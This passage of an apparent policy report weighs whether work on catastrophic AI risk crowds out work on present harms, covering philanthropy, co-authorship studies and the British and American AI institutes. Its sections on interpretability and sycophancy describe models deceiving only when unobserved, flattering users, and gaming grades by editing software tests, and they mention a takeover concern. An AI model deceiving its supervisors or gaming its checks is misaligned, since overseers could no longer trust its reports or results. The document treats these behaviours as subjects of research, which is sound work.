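None of the five funders in the first table belongs to either foundation coalition. This is the best evidence against direct crowding out, but it isn't conclusive because a donor can support a cause without joining a coalition.

Coefficient Giving's trade-offs are mostly between AI and other causes it funds, such as malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and housing reform. In a letter, its CEO writes that it tries to set budgets so that an extra dollar does about as much good in any of its funds, and acknowledges that some budget decisions are "zero-sum". When its staff decide that AI safety is more urgent than they had thought, this method should move money from global health or animal welfare to AI. Any loss to those two causes is hard to see, however, because Coefficient Giving is also significantly increasing its spending on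 both in 2026.

Some funding supports both kinds of AI work. According to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026), Coefficient Giving invited proposals in 2026 for research and projects on health and economic outcomes in a world that advanced AI may transform. It offered between $10 million and $30 million. The economic part is close to labour advocates' concerns, though it focuses on AI more powerful than today's. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants liability laws and labelling requirements as well as off-switches and limits on AI development. Liability laws and labelling requirements could also help victims of fraud or deepfakes.

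Donors who focus on present harms sometimes also consider larger dangers. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, issued with the 2023 pledge, includes a statement about steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms". Omidyar Network also belongs to Humanity AI. A foundation like this could move money between the two kinds of work, so its grant records would be more informative about crowding out than Coefficient Giving's.

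The most important shared donor may turn out to be the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its holdings in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), but it gave away only about $41 million that year. Its giving has since grown quickly. The Chinese news report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026) says the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars.

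One of its programmes, AI Resilience, covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Its head, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The first three areas include catastrophic risks, while the fourth is mostly about present harms. If the programme has a fixed budget, another grant on engineered pandemics could mean one fewer on teenagers and chatbots. So far, though, its grants for both are new funding.

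Zaremba also describes a change of view that runs against the critics' prediction. The early OpenAI team believed that making AI benefit society depended primarily on solving alignment. He still calls alignment critical, but thinks it is only one part of the problem. In this case, people who had started with controlling advanced AI added a present harm to their agenda. OpenAI made a similar addition in November 2026, when it committed $2 million to research on children's safety (*Supporting research on AI and children's safety*).

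Critics have reason to be uneasy about this source of money, because the foundation's wealth is largely in OpenAI shares and it loses money if research leads to rules that reduce OpenAI's profits. It may prefer to fund studies of how children can use chatbots safely over campaigns to keep chatbots away from them. Funding for work on present harms could then rise while independent criticism of AI companies becomes relatively scarcer. The *Bulletin* estimates the foundation's AI safety giving in 2026 at $250 million. That figure, which the first table leaves out, makes the division harder to see because it draws on the AI Resilience total, including the grants on young people.

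The foundation's other grants are just as hard to sort. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that in October 2026 it awarded $50 million to 163 American nonprofits to explore how AI can help their communities. The recipients provide social services, art and local journalism, and are free to decide against using AI. Counting these grants as present-harm work would add nearly three times Humanity AI's $18 million to that side, but helping a nonprofit try out AI is different from researching the harms AI causes.

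Funding for one kind of work can also draw people away from the other, even if no donor moves its grants. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for talented people. A researcher who studies how models deceive users could work on either fraud or loss of control. If a safety laboratory offers her twice the pay, a small group that helps fraud victims may lose her even though its grants have not changed. Studying only the overlap between donors would miss this effect, which would appear in vacancies, salaries and researchers' careers.

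### Other causes of gains and losses

In April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including some on diversity and misinformation. The Trump administration was opposing diversity programmes across the government, and researchers who study algorithmic bias were exposed to the cuts because of their subject. A fall in funding for work on present harms after 2025 could therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of the extinction warnings.

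The cuts came in the same year that Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI commitments. Private donors funded the increase and a public agency made the cuts, so the money did not move from one to the other, even though the timing looks like crowding out. The agency also cancelled diversity grants that had nothing to do with AI, and warnings about extinction cannot explain those cancellations. A fair test would therefore compare cuts to AI bias grants with cuts to similar grants on bias in fields such as medicine or schooling.

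The cuts may also affect foundations, because when a government stops paying for research or aid, its former grantees turn to private donors. In its letter, Coefficient Giving cites the retreat of government development aid as one reason it sees more good uses for its money. A foundation that rescues a cancelled health project may have less left for work on AI, and an AI group that loses funding as a result might wrongly blame changing fashions in AI policy.

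Catastrophic-risk work also lost funding suddenly in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had backed the Future Fund, which made grants for AI safety among other causes. The fund's staff resigned within days, and some grantees never received money they had been expecting. The collapse was unrelated to discrimination or any other present AI harm. It also makes growth in catastrophic-risk funding, measured from 2023, look larger than it would if FTX had survived.

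FTX's bankruptcy is hard to use as a test of whether the two sides compete for money, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which gave donors of every kind a new reason to fund work on AI. The bankruptcy removed a large donor to catastrophic-risk work for reasons unrelated to AI, so if the two sides competed, present-harm groups should have found fundraising easier afterwards. Grunewald's list shows no new grants in 2022 and some in 2023, but the release of ChatGPT could also explain that increase.

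Funding for work on catastrophic AI risk has grown since 2024 for reasons besides the open letters of 2023. Coefficient Giving attributes its new urgency largely to faster progress in AI, and says that forecasts of shorter timelines have proved more accurate than its leaders expected. Its CEO, who used to oversee its work on global health, writes that he was initially sceptical about prioritising AI risk. The AI boom has also made some potential donors richer, and the OpenAI Foundation's endowment would hardly exist without it.

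On the present-harm side, Ford's announcement of the May 2026 grants cites growing public concern about AI. In one Pew survey it mentions, half of American adults said the increased use of AI made them more concerned than excited. In another, 55% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Warnings of extinction may have added to that concern and so helped present-harm groups raise money, but job losses and chatbot scandals could have caused the concern on their own.

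### What grant records could show

The published figures are good enough to rule out a general collapse in foundation funding for work on present harms, but not the possibility that this funding would have grown faster without the extinction warnings. The totals mix multi-year commitments with annual giving and leave out most government grants.

A better study would start with donors who supported present-harm work before 2023 and could plausibly have funded either kind. Suppose two foundations, otherwise alike, each gave $10 million to present-harm work in 2022, and only the first then started a programme on catastrophic risk. If the first gives $12 million to present harms in 2025 and the second gives $15 million, the new programme has cost present-harm work $3 million, even though both foundations have increased their support. If the first gives $17 million instead, the programme has added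 $2 million, perhaps because the foundation's trustees have become more interested in AI as a whole.

The foundations would also need similar total budgets, since one with a shrinking endowment might cut everything. Knowing when and why each board changed its plans would help. American private foundations list their grants in annual tax returns, so researchers could assemble much of this history, though the returns appear late and often describe a grant in only a few words. Researchers would need to sort the grants by what recipients did with the money and spread multi-year grants over the years they covered.

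Rejected applications would be even more useful, because they show what a donor might have funded instead. If a foundation ranks its applicants and can fund only some, researchers could see whether a new safety project took the place of a project on discrimination. They could also ask the rejected group whether another donor funded the project, in which case the work was not lost. Foundations rarely publish these lists, but they could share them with researchers in confidence.

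## Whether the two research communities work together

Grants pay for researchers' time, so competition between the two kinds of AI work could also affect what researchers study and whom they work with. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, were not yet available.

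Roytburg and Miller searched for papers using 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "deepfakes". If a paper matched at least one term, they used a language model to check from its title and abstract whether safety or ethics was its main subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed papers that matched terms from only one list as "pure" safety or ethics, and papers that matched terms from both as mixed. They then combined each author's papers and classed the authors in the same way.

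| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (45%) | 2,959 (46%) | 609 (9%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27%) | 1,003 (22%) | 2,328 (51%) |

### Who writes papers with whom

Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations are between researchers on the same side. A collaboration is a link between two people who have written a paper together, counting only authors with at least two papers. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% are with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers is 68.2%. These percentages imply that, of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross between the sides. If people chose co-authors without regard to side, about half of the links would cross.

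Roytburg and Miller also looked at indirect connections, where a shared co-author or a chain of co-authors links a safety researcher and an ethics researcher who have never worked together. In the detailed results, 88.1% of the shortest chains between the two sides pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. (In the abstract, the figures are 5% of papers, not authors, and over 85% of the connections.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people.

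However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels randomly among the same authors, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the chains. So nearly all the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which is common in research. *What holds AI safety together*, an analysis by social science PhD students of 200 safety papers, likewise found that a small group of researchers with several affiliations connects the safety field itself.

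The distance between the fields is also modest. Chains of five steps or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are assigned at random. They connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so by this measure a typical ethics researcher is slightly closer to safety researchers than to other ethics researchers.

### What keyword sorting can distort

Roytburg and Miller can't be right to describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who are "exclusively focused" on one side, since half of the authors in the network are mixed. An author whose papers match only safety terms can't share a paper with one whose papers match only ethics terms. Every link between the sides must involve someone with a mixed record, whom Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned to one side for this calculation.

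The sorting also makes co-authors look more alike than they may be. Any paper they share counts towards both their labels, so two people with only a couple of papers each will often get the same label. Shuffling the labels to estimate chance removes this similarity, so some of the gap between 83% and chance comes from the method, though probably not all of it.

The 51% figure can overstate integration, because a single matching term is enough to count an author as mixed. Someone who studies jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) might mention misinformation in one abstract without ever having worked with an ethics researcher. The actual level of integration is probably somewhere between what the 83.1% and 51% figures suggest.

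More importantly, these categories do not correspond to catastrophic-risk and present-harm work. Roytburg and Miller's safety list includes "explainability", "AI misuse" and "human feedback". In their instructions to the language model, they used a paper on making language models less likely to generate harmful content as an example of a safety paper. Much of what they count as safety research therefore deals with systems people already use.

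Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found separation in what papers discuss. They had a language model score how far each of the 3,555 ethics and safety papers in their sample engaged with the other field, and 95.4% did not engage with it in any depth. Three quarters of ethics papers never referred to safety, and 60% of safety papers never referred to ethics. Only 59 papers brought the two fields' concerns together while engaging closely with both, and 32 rejected the other field outright. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field, which resembles the asymmetry Häggström noticed, but only 1.5% of ethics papers did so.

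The counts of these rare papers are rough. The researchers' scores initially agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after they read its reasons and revised some of their judgements. It is much clearer that most papers in each field do not discuss the other.

### Separate fields can both grow

Co-authorship figures do not show whether one field's growth left the other with fewer grants, staff or conference places. Heart surgeons and dermatologists, for example, rarely write papers together, but that is no evidence that heart surgery takes resources from dermatology.

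The number of papers published each year is more informative. Roytburg and Miller report these combined totals for safety and ethics:

| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (incomplete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510 | 667 | 938 | 1,181 | 1,871 | 1,275 |

The combined number of safety and ethics papers grew nearly fourfold between 2020 and 2024, with the biggest increase in the year after the extinction warnings. Safety may have gained most of the extra papers, which would have reduced ethics' share of the total. But the two fields together made up only 6% of the conference papers, so safety could grow substantially without displacing ethics.

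Another count makes it unlikely that the number of ethics papers fell. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), part of the university's annual survey of AI, reports that leading conferences accepted 992 papers on responsible AI in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, and that the number had risen every year since 2019. Responsible AI includes safety as well as fairness and privacy, so this count too is imperfect evidence about ethics alone. It also doesn't show how many ethics papers there would have been if safety research hadn't grown.

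The best evidence of crowding out comes from inside companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities, and found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing. Attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, waned as "commercial imperatives and existential risk concerns" took precedence.

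Companies have limited research staff, so this kind of displacement is plausible. But commercial pressure could have caused most of the decline, since a firm hurrying to release products has little to gain from publishing studies of their faults. Some work on bias may also now be counted as alignment, which includes training chatbots not to abuse people. If fear of extinction was the main cause, the decline should be steeper at Anthropic, whose founders took that fear seriously, than at Meta, whose chief AI scientist dismissed it for most of the period.

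Researchers could also test for crowding out by checking whether people who published on ethics before 2023 and later wrote about safety kept writing about ethics or stopped.

Working separately can do harm even when the two fields don't compete, if each fails to use the other's discoveries. How much they lose depends on how well methods for one kind of problem work on the other.

### Training from human feedback

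Most chatbots learn partly from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second system, the reward model, to give every answer a number r that predicts those choices:

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer with a reward one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one with a reward two points higher wins 88% of the time. Finally, developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher rewards.

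The formula doesn't depend on the subject of the answers, so the same method works for present harms and dangerous requests. If people mark down racist jokes and instructions for making poison, the chatbot learns to avoid the jokes and refuse to give the instructions.

A person comparing a model's answers can reject an insult, but a slight preference for men as leaders remains difficult to catch because it shows up only across many answers. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet still favoured men for leadership roles and associated negative terms with Black people, although their developers had taken steps to curb explicit bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote research finding that reducing toxic language has made some models more biased against marginalised groups.

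Dangerous requests are difficult mainly because judging the answers takes expertise. Few people can tell whether a long answer about virology would help someone build a weapon, even though most can recognise a request for a nerve agent. Safety researchers also want human feedback to work for systems with more knowledge than the people judging them, and better rules about offensive language do not address that problem.

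The two communities engage with each other most directly over this method, and they disagree about it. Reward models and related techniques appear in 25% of the papers that bridge the fields and 38% of those that reject the other side, compared with 10% of those that do not engage with it. Critics doubt that developers can combine people's conflicting values into a single target. SODA Lab's *Paper Alert* (2026) describes another objection, from an award-winning paper by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, who argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. A government could use the same method that teaches a chatbot to refuse questions about poison to make it refuse questions about a massacre.

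### Looking inside a model

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, and researchers try to work out what patterns in them represent. One tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers alone.

Suppose a model scores job applications, and researchers train a probe to recover each applicant's sex from a pattern in the model's internal activity. If suppressing that pattern changes the scores, the researchers have found a way in which sex influences the scores. They can use the same steps to look for deception, by training a probe on true and false statements and checking for the "false" pattern when the model answers a question.

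Both communities already use some of these tools. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that ethics researchers study bias with autoencoders, which re-express a model's activity as a set of features, while safety researchers use them to identify concepts inside a model. Ethics researchers have not widely adopted circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a model combine to produce an answer, though Roytburg and Miller recommend such techniques for auditing biased systems.

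Researchers can check results about bias much more easily than results about deception. To test for bias, they can submit the same application under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the scores, without looking inside the model. There is no equally simple test for deception, because a model that deceives only when it expects to get away with it may answer honestly during the test. Probes can also learn the wrong thing. Levinstein and Herrmann found that some may detect whether a sentence contains a negation instead of whether it is true.

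Interpretability is therefore more important for catching deception than for catching discrimination. A rejected applicant's lawyer may also be unable to use it, because it requires access to the model's internals, and the company selling the software can refuse that access.

### Flattery and gaming the grade

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is partly a side effect of human feedback. If people prefer a flattering wrong answer to a correct one 73% of the time, the reward model will learn to score the flattering answer one point higher, and training will then make flattery more common even if nobody intends it.

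It already affects users. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) describes a test with 368 prompts like those that people send to AI companions. Models from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic encouraged attachment more often than they set boundaries. Encouraging attachment included agreeing with users when the model shouldn't have and isolating them from other relationships.

The same mechanism is central to one account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of an AI takeover. He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. For example, a model scored on passing software tests might change the tests instead of fixing the software, which, like flattery, gets the score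 without doing what people wanted.

Sycophancy is the strongest of the three cases for complementarity, because the present harm and the catastrophic risk have the same cause. Researchers can ask a chatbot a question with and without telling it the user's opinion, then see whether the answer changes. If they find a way of grading answers that reliably favours truth over approval, it should help both a lonely user and someone supervising a powerful model. Yet in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's categories, sycophancy falls under safety and emotional over-reliance on AI falls under ethics, even though sycophancy can contribute to over-reliance.

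A fix for flattery may still fail on more capable models. A careful reader can notice flattery, but a more capable model might exploit how it is graded in ways its supervisors cannot see. Training the model against the cases they notice could leave the others in place or teach it to hide them better.

Solving the technical problem also may not protect users. A company might know how to make its chatbot less flattering and choose not to, because flattered users come back more often. Stanford HAI says that harms from an ongoing relationship with a chatbot fall outside most safety frameworks, which are designed to detect problems such as factual errors and toxic answers.

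### Methods and tests that serve one side

In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue that the two camps overlap so much that progress in one is likely to be progress in the other. The three examples support this for tools, but much less for the problems that remain once both fields have those tools.

Many methods used in one field are rarely used in the other. None of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness (keeping a model reliable when its data are noisy or someone attacks it), compared with a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field. Safety researchers almost never use participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to design it. Papers that engaged with the other field mentioned discrimination as a danger more often than the rest, but were less likely to offer methods for reducing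 unfairness. These two differences are small enough to be chance, though they appear in all three groups of engaged papers.

Stanford HAI reports that training techniques aimed at one goal, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made models worse on others. Gains in privacy, for example, reduced fairness. If a developer has to choose between these goals, the two communities may want different versions of the same model, and more funding would remove the conflict only if it paid for a better technique.

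Roytburg and Miller suggest shared benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats different groups fairly. A developer could not pass such a test by improving one result and neglecting the other. But companies could also use a pass to advertise their models. On one safety benchmark, several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when people deliberately attacked it. A company could quote the first result and leave out the second.

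Companies already choose which results to publish. Stanford HAI compared seven leading models on nine tests of responsible AI and found that only one developer had reported results for more than two of the tests, though almost all had reported capability results. Critics call it "safetywashing" when companies present such scores as proof of safety. Unless an outside body runs a shared test and publishes every result, the test could serve the company more than either research community.

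The communities can also cooperate without sharing methods. Häggström argues that ethicists and safety researchers should join forces against accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. A lawyer working on discrimination and a researcher worried about extinction might both support independent testing before release, even if they disagree about what to test.

### The dispute over the word "safety"

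Some of the conflict is about who gets to use the word "safety". Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving it for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it affects. Many ethics researchers feel that the other side has "hijacked" the conversation. The word "ethics" is also misleading as a label for one side, since concern for future generations is an ethical position too.

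In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that safety research has always been broader than its reputation. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, for instance a classifier that fails on corrupted images. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, including theoretical work on self-modifying and superintelligent systems. About two thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical methods, and very few dealt explicitly with extinction (Kasirzadeh, 2025, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*).

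The breadth partly reflects how they searched. They looked for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" alone matches a lot of ordinary engineering papers. They also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears, and acknowledge this limitation. Their review shows that plenty of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it doesn't measure what share of all safety research that is.

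ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* defines safety even more broadly, including algorithmic fairness and gender bias among its research clusters. Under that definition, a new paper on biased hiring software counts as growth in safety research, so it hardly makes sense to ask whether safety has crowded out ethics.

Kasirzadeh wants policymakers to adopt a broad meaning, with extinction as one concern among many. She cites aviation, where simple inspections developed into strict standards over decades, to answer the objection that fixes for today's systems will not work on superintelligence. But aviation regulators learned much from crashes, and people may not get a second chance after losing control of a superintelligent system. Her suggestion that visible benefits now could help sustain investment in reducing long-term risks is more convincing, though she presents no evidence that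 this has happened.

A broad definition of AI safety would recognise more people's work and might make cooperation easier, but it would also make it harder to tell which problems that work addresses. A company could announce a large safety budget without saying how much went to protecting loan applicants and how much to controlling its next model.

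## How government AI institutes and summits chose their risks

Separate foundations can fund work on present AI harms and work on catastrophic risk, but a summit has one agenda and a public institute has one team. If concern about catastrophe takes attention or resources from work on present harms, this is likely to happen in governments. The critics' best example is Britain, which held the first AI Safety Summit and founded the first state institute to test advanced models.

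### The agenda at Bletchley Park

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the organisers limited the discussion mostly to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. They chose to focus on two dangers, misuse (for example in biological or cyber attacks) and loss of control.

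The organisers left out misinformation, discrimination and mass automation. They said they did not want to minimise these risks, but thought that national governments and existing international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, could deal with them best. In Britain, a white paper on AI regulation was supposed to cover them. The organisers invited only about 100 people, to keep the discussion small and focused.

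Critics had been asking for the summit to have a wider scope since the government published its plans in September, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported. Two days before the opening, more than 100 civil society organisations called the summit "a missed opportunity" in an open letter, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). They said it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also complained, as quoted by the signatory UNI Global Union, that the event was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from systems built by the same corporations that wanted to shape the rules.

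The critics were right that discussing biological weapons at Bletchley left less time for hiring software, a choice the organisers had made openly. Whether present harms lost anything outside Bletchley depends on what the other forums did. The Council of Europe finished a treaty on AI and human rights the following year, which supports the organisers' reasoning. The British alternative was weaker, because the white paper asked existing regulators to apply general principles without giving them a new law. In September 2023 the government had also disbanded the outside advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, its unit for responsible use of AI, while building up a taskforce on frontier models. Ministers may have lost interest in the unit's work as they gained interest in frontier models, although governments close advisory boards for many reasons.

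The summit also gave present harms some publicity. One roundtable on the first day covered how frontier AI might affect elections, equality and crime. Vice-President Kamala Harris, who came to London for the summit, argued in a speech that when an old man loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, that is existential for him. Her speech would probably have reached a much smaller audience without the summit.

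### A safety institute with bias in its remit

At the summit Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, officials promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives four priorities for its first tests:

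- abilities that attackers could misuse, for example in cybercrime or chemistry;
- effects on society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination;
- the strength of the safeguards that developers build into their systems;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators.

The department also suggested that the institute might develop ways to find bias in training data. So in autumn 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the government included discrimination in the remit of a body created largely because of worry about catastrophe. At least on paper, this is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

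In practice the institute did little visible work on bias. Its first technical results, published in May 2024, covered cyber attacks, chemistry, biology, autonomous agents and safeguards. That September it published a study of whether people want AI to behave more like a human, and in October it invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 for work on making society safer as AI spreads. It has since been renamed the AI Security Institute. Its list of blog posts goes back to February 2024, and no title from before or after the renaming mentions bias or discrimination. Titles are only a rough guide to a team's work, but bias was evidently never one of the institute's main subjects.

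### Why Britain replaced "safety" with "security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would study the most serious risks, such as the use of AI for hacking, fraud, child sexual abuse and making weapons, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

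In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned". In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute interpreted the change as a turn towards defence and national security, and said that frontier models carry serious risks of their own in those areas.

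Ministers insisted that very little had changed. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security "from the start". Kyle also said in a written statement that the team's work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). But Fortune (2025) pointed out that the institute had explicitly addressed social issues such as the manipulation of public opinion. The founding paper shows that the government did drop part of the remit, but Kyle was mostly right about the published work.

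Kyle (2025) also told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that bias work would continue elsewhere, through his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on checking AI systems. The challenge had opened in October 2023 with up to £400,000. The institute's Alignment Project has since raised almost seventy times as much, though partly from outside partners.

Competition between the two concerns could explain why bias was dropped from the institute's remit, but the timing does not fit well. Kyle contrasted bias with "the most serious risks", and an institute with limited specialist staff has to leave something out. Yet bias entered the remit when public alarm about extinction was fresh and left it when ministers were playing that alarm down. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, the speech that accompanied the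 renaming, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". A simple trade-off between present harms and catastrophic risk would also not have made fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms too, more prominent in the institute's work.

The change of government in London is a poor explanation too, because Labour had left the remit alone for seven months. Donald Trump's return to office in January is a better one. Fortune found Kyle's message very similar to American calls to avoid being risk-averse about AI. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* noted that, days before the renaming, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international statement on AI. American politics would also explain why the British government mentioned bias and free speech together. Testing a loan model for racial discrimination has little to do with speech,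 but Trump's supporters often described work on bias and misinformation as censorship. This evidence is circumstantial, and no published document shows that ministers were trying to please Washington.

The official record best supports security and growth as the reasons for the change. The government announced the new name at a security conference, together with an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy. Kyle argued that Britain could not enjoy AI's benefits without controlling its dangers. He kept loss of control in the institute's remit, and wrote to Onwurah that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Ministers probably chose the institute's emphasis for reasons of security and growth, though American politics may have influenced which topics they disowned by name. Competition with catastrophic risk made bias easier to drop, but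 there is little sign that it prompted the change.

### What the British institute has done since

The institute has published more than 70 blog posts since the renaming. About ten deal mainly with harms to ordinary users or the public, including fraud, voters' use of chatbots, workplace productivity and flattery by chatbots. Most of the rest cover cyber attacks, safeguards, loss of control and testing methods. In December 2025 the institute and the child safety organisation Thorn published a protocol on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse (AI Security Institute, *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). The institute also helped shape legislation that lets authorised organisations test whether models can produce such images.

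Some of this research is substantial. In a review of trends that December, the AI Security Institute reported that a third of people in a representative British survey of 2,028 had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Its researchers also studied an online forum for users of Character.AI, an AI companion service. During one outage, posting rose to more than thirty times the usual rate. Many posts during outages described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep.

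The institute surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, using a chatbot and searching the internet had almost the same effect on people's political knowledge. Separate experiments showed that larger models were more persuasive, but that training a model to persuade had a larger effect than increasing its size. The same techniques tended to make the model's claims less accurate.

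The persuasion results matter for both kinds of risk, because a model that can mislead a voter may also be able to mislead the people supervising it. The institute seems to choose which social harms to study based on this overlap. It looks for effects "closely coupled with capability progress" and leaves out more diffuse economic and environmental ones. Persuasion qualifies because it becomes a bigger problem as models improve, while an old, simple program that rejects loan applicants because of where they live doesn't qualify, however much damage it does.

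The institute's grants are more lopsided than its publications. In April 2025 it funded 20 projects on AI's wider effects on society, with up to £200,000 for each, or at most £4 million in total. The Alignment Project has £27 million. But both programmes made their first grants after the institute was renamed, so the larger one did not visibly replace the smaller.

People who suffer discrimination lost less from the renaming than the headlines suggested, because the institute was never a regulator. Even under its first remit, it could not have ordered an employer to stop using biased software. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to demand access to models and relies on companies' goodwill. But discrimination researchers did lose a possible ally with unusual technical skill and early access to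 new systems.

### What the American institute lost

The Biden administration announced an American AI Safety Institute in 2023, which made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on access to their models. After Trump took office, the institute's instructions changed before it was renamed. In March 2025 Wired reported that its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had sent outside research partners a new agreement. The agency had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It no longer encouraged them to find and fix discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth, and it had dropped its interest in labelling synthetic content, which can help people recognise deepfakes. It asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" instead.

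That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* adds two aims, preventing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and securing American dominance of international standards.

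When the government lost interest in safety, work on fairness lost even more support than safety did. If work on catastrophe had been holding it back, it should have gained. The change of president is the best explanation by far, since the new administration was also cutting diversity work unrelated to AI. National security helps to explain which subjects survived. Misuse for weapons survived because it is also a national security matter, whereas loss of control was not among Lutnick's examples. Work on hacking also continued, and in July 2026 the American centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

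### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The summits after Bletchley paid progressively less attention to catastrophe. The table shows each host's emphasis and what AI companies promised.

| Summit | Official emphasis | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | To work with governments on testing new models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | To set limits on severe risks, and not to release models that exceed them |
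| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust and governance | No new joint promise on severe risks |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | People, planet and progress | To share data on how people use AI, and to test models in more languages |

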